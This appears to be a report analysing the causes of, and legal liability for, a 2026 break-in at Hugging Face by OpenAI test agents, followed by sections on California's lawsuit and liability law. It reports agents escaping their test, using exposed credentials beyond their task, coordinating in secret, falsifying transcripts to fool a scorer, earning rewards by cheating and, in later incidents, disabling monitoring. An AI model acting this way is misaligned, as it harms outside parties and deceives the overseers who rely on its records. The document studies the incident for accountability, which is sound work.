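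| 9 July | Agents work out how to produce flags without breaking into their targets. They also take over a rented computer outside OpenAI |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials in public and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents get Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential data, then run their own commands on them. Hundreds of agents join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at about 01:30, for unknown reasons. Others go on to take private data |
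| 13 July | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, and announces this the next day |

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The attackers ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

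By 9 July the agents could produce the flag for any task, but under their instructions they would fail if they used any flaw other than the specified one. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring model would check their transcripts, the records of each agent's actions and reasoning. They therefore looked for ways to make a shortcut look legitimate, and searched Hugging Face for information about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag, without attacking anyone.

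Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another went ahead, noting "task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

It took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure to establish who was responsible, whereas neither NotPetya insurance dispute ever settled that question. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face could not tell which model was attacking it, so a quick answer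 depended on OpenAI searching its own files and sharing what it found.

### Which contributors made a difference

The evidence points to at least eleven contributors. The third column applies the but-for test to each one, and the fourth shows whether anyone has tested the answer.

| Contributor | Evidence | Would the attack have happened without it? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents could not solve as set | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved | Probably not on this scale | No |
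| A mistaken belief about scoring | 97 of 100 attackers examined wanted access to the scorer or information about it | Probably not | No |
| A shared package store | It carried the main board and gave agents a route to the internet | Probably not in this form | Partly |
| Safeguards switched off for testing | Agents ran without the filters and instructions used in OpenAI's products | Probably not, or with far fewer agents | Partly |
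| Credentials that others left exposed | An agent found 14 in one public dataset | Uncertain, since agents had found others in May | No |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's systems | Agents used them to get from user accounts into its servers | Not by this route | No |
| One coordinating agent | It sent about 10% of assignments while active | Probably yes | No |
| Persuasion between agents | 25 of the same 100 attackers had an assignment or division of labour as a motive | Probably, with fewer agents | No |
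| Training to cooperate | Serious unauthorised communication rose during training | Unknown | No |
| Training that rewarded cheating | Some agents earned rewards for getting around the rules | Unknown | No |
| Late detection | OpenAI had warnings on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July | Probably not, if OpenAI had stopped the tests | No |

The evidence about unsolvable tasks is strong but indirect. ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot break into 30–40% of the targets using the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The first note in May also came from an agent that could not get a file it needed.

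But some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so the time they spent may explain part of the pattern. Rerunning the test without those tasks would help separate the two explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

The mistaken belief about scoring looks like an equally important cause. If the agents had known that nobody would check how they got the flag, most of the attackers would have lost their main reason to search Hugging Face. Telling them this would not have been a good remedy, because they would then have cheated without attacking anyone, and OpenAI would have overestimated their hacking ability. The figure of 97 came from an AI system's reading of the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check that reading carefully.

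OpenAI's response to the July crash was close to an experiment on the message board. Its staff erased the old board on 6 July and blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator control. About a day after the tests restarted, the agents had a new board that used folder names as messages. The new store still let agents see one another's activity, so this episode does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had given each agent a separate store. Agents also shared some files through outside services, which might have replaced part of the board.

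OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would also prevent it from measuring how well a model can hack. After the attack, it ran experiments to test them. In preliminary results, the instructions and software setup from its coding product cut agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the transcripts tested.

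These results suggest that the missing safeguards were a but-for cause of the attack's size, but it is less certain that they were a but-for cause of the break-in itself. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, about seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Flagging an action also makes a difference only if the action is then blocked.

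The exposed credentials belonged to Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the test. Without these credentials, the agents would have struggled to upload the dataset that got them into the servers, because OpenAI saw no sign that they managed to create their own accounts. But agents in an unrelated training run had found six other exposed credentials in May, so removing the 14 that an agent found on 10 July might only have delayed the attack until another agent found more.

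Of the contributing causes, OpenAI had the most chances to change detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and not restarted it until agents could no longer communicate, the July attack would probably not have happened. Each missed warning that could have led OpenAI to stop the tests for good was therefore probably a but-for cause, like each failed safeguard in the invoice case.

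OpenAI now has a monitor that reads agents' reasoning, and it said this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It did not describe a test of that claim. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and those who investigated the 27 June alert left the test running. Hugging Face may have lost time too, because the attack spread over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week."

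The causes in training are the hardest to test. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed old training runs, it found that agents had sometimes improvised channels outside the tool and that training had then reinforced this. In one run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind rose sharply. The same model increasingly probed its surroundings for ways around a task. In one example, an agent copied a hidden answer into its submission and received a reward.

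OpenAI concluded that training had probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. That is plausible, but a rise during training does not show how much training affected the agents in July. Measuring that effect would require training a similar model without those rewards and giving it the same test.

Most of these contributors were probably but-for causes of an attack on this scale, so the test rules out few of them. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation of the agents' behaviour. It called the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents had been leaving messages since May. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company accepted that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

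### The case for a ringleader

The agents named themselves. One of them, PHASEONE10841, founded the main board by asking for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes. The new agent then took charge of the effort to fool the scorer and divided the work among hundreds of agents. It told some of them to recruit others for experiments that could ruin the recruits' chances of passing.

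Wijk and colleagues estimated that this coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, they found nine that had received work traceable to the coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

These numbers measure influence over the board, not over the break-in. Most of the coordinating agent's assignments were about fooling the scorer. Once the attack was under way, it sent some orders in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to stop pursuing this when other agents found no connection. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was not a primary coordinator of the attack. JAN183411, the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, did more to organise that stage,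 and there were at least ten other important coordinators.

There is a stronger case that the founder pointed the agents towards Hugging Face. On 9 July it noticed a restricted dataset there and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. But the idea of looking there did not depend on one agent. OpenAI found that agents were already trying to get material from Hugging Face on 8 July, and others had searched the site in May.

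Another group of agents had started a smaller board about five hours before the founder started the larger one, and the founder did not know about it. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. At least three altered their own transcripts before another agent published the method that spread. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and many had the same or similar tasks, so it is not surprising that they kept having the same ideas. If one of them had been missing, another would probably have done the same thing a little later.

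Events on 12 July also weaken the ringleader reading. At about 01:30 a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside their control shut them down. All eleven agents that an AI classifier had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents still took a large private dataset, joined Hugging Face's internal network and copied its source code. The coordinators were therefore not needed for the later damage, though they may have been needed earlier, because the remaining agents relied on access the group had already gained.

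Removing any single participant would probably have changed little, so few of the 700 agents were but-for causes of the break-in. They resemble the people who push the bus over the cliff, though some agents contributed discoveries that others did not. The NESS test might still count many of the agents as causes, but nobody has tested which groups of them would have been enough for the break-in. The outside investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. (Audita, described later, calculates degrees of responsibility from such records.)

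The result also depends on what counts as one contributor. Each agent looks almost irrelevant on its own, as each local outbreak did in the pandemic claims. If all the copies of the research model count as one contributor, that model was very probably a but-for cause, since OpenAI found that it drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly, supplied the other 5% or so of the agents. The model is the more useful unit for deciding what to change, because OpenAI trained it once and then launched it thousands of times. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, as the next section explains.

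### Records that the agents could alter

Almost everything known about individual agents comes from their transcripts. Some agents learned to falsify these to convince the supposed scorer that they had broken into their targets in the approved way. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) showed a command or result that was not the real one.

All the false entries they found were small tests and easy to recognise. More careful falsification would be harder to notice, and their search missed at least one known case, in the founder's transcript. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is mildly reassuring about their motives, but false entries mislead human investigators too.

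OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both reports could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different record. However, Wijk and colleagues guessed that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like the ones they received.

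Some transcripts also ended early, and technical resets had wiped parts of others, so the investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wide control of the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

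The investigators also had to reconstruct the time of each action. In a check against known times, their estimates were typically within 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours off. Such errors matter little for the overall sequence, but they could change who appears to have done something first. The investigators suggested that timing errors were one reason three agents seemed to have falsified their transcripts before the better-known method appeared.

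There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attackers had been copies of the same model. The copies doing the analysis produced more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data. Another described an agent that had submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

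The problem affects some findings more than others. The finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack on 11 July is fairly secure, because it rests on many transcripts and thousands of messages. Claims about why a particular agent joined, or who persuaded it, often depend on an AI system's summary of one long transcript.

Hugging Face's records provide a partial check, since they come from the victim's side. They can help confirm what the agents did to the company's systems, but not what the agents were thinking. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was not among the attackers. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands.

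### Who decides what investigators can see

OpenAI invited the investigators and decided what they would examine. They agreed on seven questions about the attack, covering 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as only 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and the later break-in at OpenAI's own systems. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's account of the contributing factors that reflect most directly on its decisions.

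OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigation improved a great deal because OpenAI kept cooperating. The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site with a selection of transcripts, which grew to about 285. During a second visit, they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to agents in their collection and succeeded with only three. OpenAI ran a larger check, confirmed that most of the activity was missing from the collection, and gathered about 1,200 transcripts for a third visit, including some the investigators already had. The investigators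 learned on this last visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their transcripts.

This is the best argument for making independent investigation compulsory. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false. An investigator with legal powers could demand the full records at the start and examine training and safeguards even if the developer objected. Pressure for disclosure had begun soon after the attack. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the break-in. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would publish what it learned.

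Wijk and colleagues argued for cooperation. They credited OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, making nine researchers available and answering questions before its own inquiry had finished. They thought this set "an excellent precedent". METR depends on good relations with developers, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

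They also disclosed that this worry had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. This disclosure makes the report more trustworthy, but it also strengthens the case for legal powers to compel access, since investigators who did not need an invitation would not have to consider whether their findings might jeopardise the next one. Such powers would not replace the help that OpenAI's researchers gave in explaining how the data fitted together, and a company that feared liability might help less. A workable rule could require developers to preserve and hand over complete records after a serious incident, while leaving them free to invite outside researchers sooner.

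## California's suit against OpenAI: from misaligned behaviour to company liability

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* traces the attack to decisions that people at the company made before it began. The case hardly depends on why hundreds of agents joined the attack, which the outside investigators had tried to work out.

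These are allegations, which Bonta makes "based on information and belief". No court has ruled on them.

Others had already blamed OpenAI. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states criticised the company's "complete lack of oversight and transparency", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an earlier suit in which a legal nonprofit alleged that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control.

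### What the two claims require

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about how safely it tested them.

To win penalties or a court order under this law, the attorney general has to prove that the practice occurred, but not that it caused a loss. A deception claim requires only that members of the public were likely to be deceived. Bonta can therefore use the break-in as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false, without showing that those assurances caused it. The deception claim could succeed even if a judge decided that other people's exposed credentials were the main cause of the attack.

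Private plaintiffs have a harder task, because since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice. This requirement applies to the four nonprofits that filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same law, four days before Bonta sued.

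Causation matters more when the suit seeks money. Bonta wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost through its practices, and he wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). But restitution under this law covers only money or property that the defendant acquired through the practice. OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face spent responding to the attack, so Hugging Face would probably need its own suit to recover it. The penalties would go to public funds.

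The size of the penalties depends on what counts as one violation. Each defendant would owe up to $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted, and up to $1.75 million if each of the 700 attacking agents did. Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

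The second claim is public nuisance. Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have created or helped create the nuisance.

A break-in that affected one company and ended in July does not fit this definition well. Bonta instead presents the nuisance as the continuing danger that OpenAI's testing poses to anyone who relies on a connected computer. The state then has to prove that OpenAI's practices are creating a threat to the public, which is easier than proving exactly what caused one company's loss. The main remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger.

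OpenAI could answer that it has already removed much of the danger. In August it announced more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). Bonta, however, cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The report is good evidence of a continuing risk, but it came out after the attack, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July.

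### From the agents' choices to the company's

Bonta refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while testing them in an environment they could exploit, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

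In this account, the agents' decision to attack is the danger that made the testing careless, just as inattention is the danger that a driver-monitoring system exists to control. The decision is therefore not a new cause that came after the company's mistakes. In tort law terms, the break-in was within the scope of the risk.

The missed warnings are the strongest of the three points, because OpenAI's own timeline includes warnings in May and June. The point about safeguards is weaker, because OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove its filters while measuring hacking ability. The better criticism is that OpenAI removed the filters without making sure isolation and monitoring would contain the agents.

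Bonta's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from what OpenAI told his office. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement reported in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The number suggests a pattern, but only incidents that OpenAI knew about before July could have warned it of this attack. Later ones support the nuisance claim instead. Severity also matters, since "loss of control" could describe both an agent that leaves a forbidden note and one that breaks into another company. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details and answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, the company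 holds most of the evidence on whether the attack was foreseeable. (European law has presumptions for cases like this, which the next section covers.)

According to the published timeline, OpenAI began shutting down the tests after its own security alert on 19 July, and it contacted Hugging Face before Hugging Face contacted it. His statement that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack therefore needs qualifying. The alert still came six days after the attack had ended.

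### The substantial factor test

California courts usually decide causation in tort by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the state's supreme court rejected a jury instruction that used the term "proximate cause", partly because jurors tended to think it meant the cause nearest in time or place. Today's standard instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

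The test usually includes the but-for test, but courts make an exception for overdetermination, as in the case of the two fires.

*People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017) shows how the test works in a public nuisance case with many contributors. Ten California cities and counties sued three companies that had made or sold lead paint, or taken over businesses that had. In the first half of the twentieth century, these businesses promoted the paint for use inside homes, although they knew it could poison children. Other manufacturers sold similar paint, painters and homeowners chose to use it, and some owners later let it peel.

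The companies argued that too many independent decisions separated their advertisements from the lead now on people's walls. A state appeals court disagreed, holding that the companies' promotion had helped create demand and was a substantial factor in the nuisance. The cities and counties did not have to prove which company's paint was on which wall.

But the judges found no adequate evidence that the promotion had led people to use lead paint in houses built after 1950, so they limited the companies' liability to older houses. The trial judge had ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion, jointly and severally, into a fund for removing the hazard. In 2019 they settled for $305 million.

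By the same reasoning, Bonta should not have to identify which of the 700 agents mattered most. OpenAI trained the models, launched the agents and controlled the test environment, so its conduct as a whole was clearly more than a trivial contribution. Focusing on OpenAI's conduct avoids the problem that removing almost any one agent would not have changed the outcome.

The test is less decisive for individual lapses. If responders had stopped the test on 27 June but restarted it a week later with the same shared package store, the attack might still have happened. A judge who has to order specific changes would need to know which lapses made a difference.

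In the lead paint ruling, the judges relied on evidence that the companies knew about the hazard when they promoted the paint for homes. Bonta has to prove that OpenAI similarly knew its testing was hazardous, and general warnings about AI-powered hacking may not be enough. Evidence that staff knew these agents had already escaped would be much stronger.

### OpenAI's answer and possible defences

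OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says he also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. His statement was not a formal legal defence, but OpenAI might make a similar argument in court, and the facts of the break-in suggest two others.

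One possible defence is that nobody could have foreseen the attack, which OpenAI had earlier called an outlier. Under Hart and Honoré's scheme, the agents' choices would not break the causal chain the way free human actions do, so OpenAI would have to show something closer to a freak coincidence.

That would be difficult in California, because a defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a telephone booth, less than two years after another car had struck a booth in the same place. The state's supreme court held that a jury could find the second crash foreseeable. OpenAI may not have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about scoring, but several weeks earlier it had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

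OpenAI could also blame the exposed credentials, which Hugging Face's users had left in a public dataset. Boone reports OpenAI's explanation that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. KQED also describes the credentials as stolen and, despite their exposure, compares Hugging Face's credentials and database to a bank vault, not something left on the pavement.

Those users may have been careless, but carelessness is not normally enough to supersede an earlier cause. If the credentials were already public when OpenAI launched the agents, the users' mistake came before the launch and could not supersede it. Their carelessness therefore does little to help OpenAI against the state.

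The division of fault could matter more if Hugging Face sued for its losses. A jury could assign some fault to Hugging Face for its own security flaws and some to the users. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as the cost of repairing servers, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. Hugging Face's losses would be almost entirely economic, so it could recover the users' share from OpenAI, although its own share of the fault would reduce its damages.

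The claim that the problem is industry-wide has some support. Platkin LLP's complaint alleges that, after the break-in, reports emerged that several companies were investigating dozens, and eventually thousands, of cases in which AI models had acted without human control. It also alleges that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and gave Philadelphia police a false report.

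In tort law, a practice can be negligent even if it is common in the industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. OpenAI's argument that the problem is industry-wide also weakens its other defence, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every major laboratory has identified it.

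A better version of the argument would be that no laboratory yet knows how to prevent such behaviour reliably. If so, even a careful company might have suffered the same break-in. This would be a strong answer to an allegation that OpenAI trained its models badly, but it wouldn't excuse leaving a test running after staff saw agents misuse it.

### What AB 316 rules out

Under AB 316, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

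Defendants can still contest liability under the statute by presenting evidence about causation and foreseeability, or by arguing that another person or company was at fault. In the invoice case from the start of this report, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that the employee's careless approval caused the loss, that the hidden text was an attack it could not have foreseen, or that the bank deserved more of the blame.

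The banned argument is not always easy to tell apart from the permitted ones. A defendant cannot use the defence that the agents decided to attack by themselves, but the statute allows the argument that nobody could have foreseen that decision. Both arguments describe the same event, so a judge would have to make sure the second does not simply restate the first. OpenAI might also argue that the statute does not apply to Bonta's suit, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff and Bonta is seeking penalties and court orders on behalf of the public.

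AB 316 prevents a defendant from assigning fault to a machine that cannot pay, but it doesn't determine who gets the fault instead. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors to leave the AI out when dividing fault, some moved its share to the victim, and a California jury could do the same.

### Who should answer for misaligned behaviour

Lawyers and politicians disagree about what the liability rule should be. Their proposals divide roughly into negligence, strict liability for developers, and responsibility for those who deploy or use AI.

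The law professor Bryan Choi argued for a negligence standard in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). Under that standard, a company would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Choi's main reason is that negligence focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems rather than on the technology. Bonta's case has much the same focus, although he did not plead negligence.

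The strongest objection to negligence is that it leaves victims uncompensated when a careful company's system does harm. Negligence also works badly when nobody knows what careful training looks like. A court can ask whether OpenAI should have given each agent a separate package store, but it would struggle to decide whether different training rewards would have made the agents less likely to cheat.

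Gabriel Weil, another law professor, wants strict liability for this reason. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed treating advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would pay for the resulting harm however careful they had been, which would give them a reason to look for precautions that no court could specify. Weil would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse, because nobody could collect compensation after a catastrophe.

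Critics object that developers would pay for risks they could not reduce, including some that a deployer could have easily avoided, and might therefore withhold useful systems. Punitive damages for near misses would also require a jury to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

Existing strict liability rules do not easily fit the break-in. An activity usually counts as abnormally dangerous only if it remains seriously risky even with reasonable care, but Bonta says OpenAI could have prevented the attack with proper safeguards. Strict product liability generally applies to products a company has put on the market, but most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model.

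It is a more natural fit for public chatbots. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines strict product liability with negligence. Florida's suit over ChatGPT does the same, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also pleads public nuisance. Plaintiffs do not have to choose one theory at the start.

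Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would place more responsibility on users. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors that AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible for deciding whether to rely on the AI. This makes sense when a doctor can check a diagnosis before acting on it.

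Users often cannot see or correct the cause of misaligned behaviour. A company that buys an agent did not choose its training and may have only seconds to stop it. Publishing a list of known failures helps with those failures but not with new ones.

The choice of rule would make little difference to OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in, because it was both the developer and the company running the agents. It would matter much more in a case like PocketOS, where the model's developer was not the company using the agent:

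| Approach | Hugging Face break-in | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI pays if reasonable precautions would have prevented the attack | Each company answers for its own carelessness, including PocketOS |
| Strict liability for developers | OpenAI pays even if it was careful | Anthropic pays even if it was careful, perhaps with a reduction for PocketOS's own mistakes |
| Responsibility for deployers and users | OpenAI pays because it ran the agents | PocketOS bears its own loss and answers to its customers |

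### The federal push for liability

In autumn 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks also supported making developers pay for unsafe products, and argued that existing liability laws would work better than new safety rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

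On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's new AI task force said companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for delay.

Courts can apply existing law without waiting for Congress, but legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws might not be strong enough for the federal government to act against harm by AI agents. The main federal hacking statute, for example, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

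The larger dispute is over which company should pay. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. He said it was equally unclear whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. An agent's behaviour often depends on both the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which gives it tasks, tools and passwords.

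The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

That rule would work best in extreme cases. A bank that retrained a model to ignore its safety limits would be liable, and one that used the model exactly as sold would usually not be. PocketOS falls between the two. It left a powerful credential where the agent could find it, but it did not modify Claude or deliberately misuse it. A court would have to decide how much of the loss came from the model's guess and how much from the credential that let the agent act on it.

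## The EU product liability directive: who must prove the cause

Bonta complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information. An injured person who sues an AI company can easily have the same problem, because the company usually holds records of what its system did. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets courts order companies to disclose such evidence. In some cases, courts must also presume a causal link that the claimant cannot fully prove.

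The directive replaces a 1985 product liability law. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products. Manufacturers are strictly liable for damage from defective products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to the preamble, a company that builds a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour does harm. A company would therefore gain little by arguing that its agent had acted on its own.

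### A home agent that wipes a family's files

Suppose that in 2027 a father buys a home AI agent that manages his family's files. A Dutch company (the maker) sells the agent under its own brand. A small software firm (the supplier) wrote the component that lets the family control the agent by phone. From the start, this component has a flaw that also lets strangers send the agent commands.

The maker finds the flaw and offers an update that fixes it, but the father ignores the reminders for two months. An attacker then uses the flaw to order the agent to delete everything on the family's drive, which has no backup. Specialists charge €10,000 to recover the photos and private documents, and another €4,000 for the father's accounts from his freelance work.

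The father has to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. He doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The father can ask the court to order disclosure once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The maker's notice about the update might be enough. The court could then order the maker to hand over test results, security reports and records of the agent's commands. It can also require the maker to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

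One useful document might be a manufacturer's report to the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may attend a hearing. The maker can also ask for relevant evidence that the father holds.

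The court must presume that the agent was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. It must also presume this if the father shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. These presumptions do not cover the causal link.

Two other presumptions can establish the causal link. Under one, the court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect". Deleted files are a typical result of a flaw that lets strangers send commands, so the father would probably benefit from this rule. Under the preamble, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. The rule is therefore less useful for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, which have few precedents.

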